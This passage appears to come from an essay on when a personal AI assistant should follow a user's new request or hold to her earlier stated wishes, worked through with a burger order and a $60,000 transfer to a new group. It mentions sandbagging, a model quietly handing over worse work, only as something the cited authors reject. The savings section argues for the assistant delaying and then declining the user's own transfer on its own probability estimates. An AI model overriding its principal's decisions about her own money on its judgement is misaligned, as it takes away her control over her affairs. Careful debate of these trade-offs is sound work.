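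Askell and Carlsmith also say that firm rules, rather than judgement, make most sense when errors would be very harmful, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All of these conditions can apply to a large transfer of money, though hardly any apply to a burger. If Claude declines something, they want it to do so openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector", and never to hand over deliberately worse work while implying that it is the best it can do. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described.

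### Alice's fast food

Suppose Alice tells her assistant at eleven at night to forget what she said in the spring and order a burger. The assistant can first check whether her values have changed. One burger is no evidence of a lasting change, so the order shouldn't alter the assistant's model of what she values.

The assistant still has Alice's instruction to refuse. The most likely causes of her request are hunger, a bad day and news from her doctor, and the assistant can't tell which it is without asking. The request departs from her instruction for only one dinner. Alice is also the right judge, since she understands what she is ordering and nothing suggests that anyone is controlling her. Being refused by her own software would probably be about as bad for her as eating a burger she later regrets, so the threshold for refusing is around a 50% chance of regret. Even if the assistant put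 that chance at 40%, it should place the order.

Asking is very little trouble, so the assistant should ask first, perhaps "In April you asked me to refuse these. Do you want to go ahead tonight?" If she mentions an all-clear from her doctor, the assistant can drop the old instruction. If she just says yes, it orders the food and treats this as a one-night exception. The next day it asks whether she wants to keep the instruction, change it or drop it. If she had written a better instruction, such as a twenty-minute wait for orders after ten, the assistant would make her wait the twenty minutes and then order.

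Suppose she starts ordering a burger every second night and sets off the CUSUM alarm. The assistant should look for a cause, starting with its own messages. If it has been telling her not to worry so much about her health, it should show her those messages, correct anything false in them and suggest that she talk to her doctor, who had no part in the change. If she hears all this and still prefers burgers, the assistant should update its model, because the choice is hers, even though it may be bad for her health.

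### Alice's savings

In the other version, Alice joined a new group two months ago. Tonight she asks the assistant to send the group all her savings, $60,000, before midnight.

The assistant can't wait weeks to see whether the change lasts, because the transfer would be complete by then. It should start with what caused the change, and find out who suggested the gift, who set the deadline, and whether the group has discouraged her from seeing her sister. It should also check whether she can say what would make her reconsider, and whether it recommended the group to her itself. Then it can compare the request with the last record she endorsed. If she had set the money aside for retirement in that record, the gift would be close to the worst option by her old standard. If she has talked for years about giving everything away, the request is close to what she already wanted, and there is much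 less reason to worry.

Suppose that 20% of requests like this are harmful and the tests are as accurate as before. A flag raises the probability to 67%, and a clean result lowers it to 5%. If a two-week delay costs Alice 1 point when the gift is sound, and prevents half of a 100-point loss when it isn't, the threshold for delaying is

$$\frac{1}{1+0.5\times100} \approx 2\%.$$

The assistant should therefore wait even if every test finds no problem. The numbers are invented, but the result holds for a wide range of them, because getting the money two weeks later will rarely do a sound cause much harm. If the deadline turns out to be real and important, such as the due date on a friend's hospital bill, waiting does more harm and the assistant has to redo the calculation.

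Financial firms already work in a similar way. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, lets a firm initially hold a withdrawal for up to 15 business days if it reasonably suspects that somebody is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or who has an impairment that leaves her unable to protect her own interests. Firms must also try to get the name of a trusted contact from each customer. A surprising new enthusiasm doesn't justify a hold unless there are also signs of exploitation.

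The assistant should tell Alice what it is doing, why, and when the delay ends. It shouldn't lock her out of her account, and if she makes the transfer herself, her bank can apply its own checks. It should call her sister only if Alice agreed to that beforehand or agrees now. Sending the money in small instalments is a risky compromise because each payment could bind her more closely to the group.

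If after two weeks Alice still can't name anything that would change her mind, and the group still tells her not to talk to her family, the assistant should keep declining to make this one transfer, help her with everything else, and offer to reconsider on a fixed date. If she has talked to her sister, read the group's accounts and kept enough money to live on, and she asks again, the assistant should send the money, even though she would have been appalled by this last spring.
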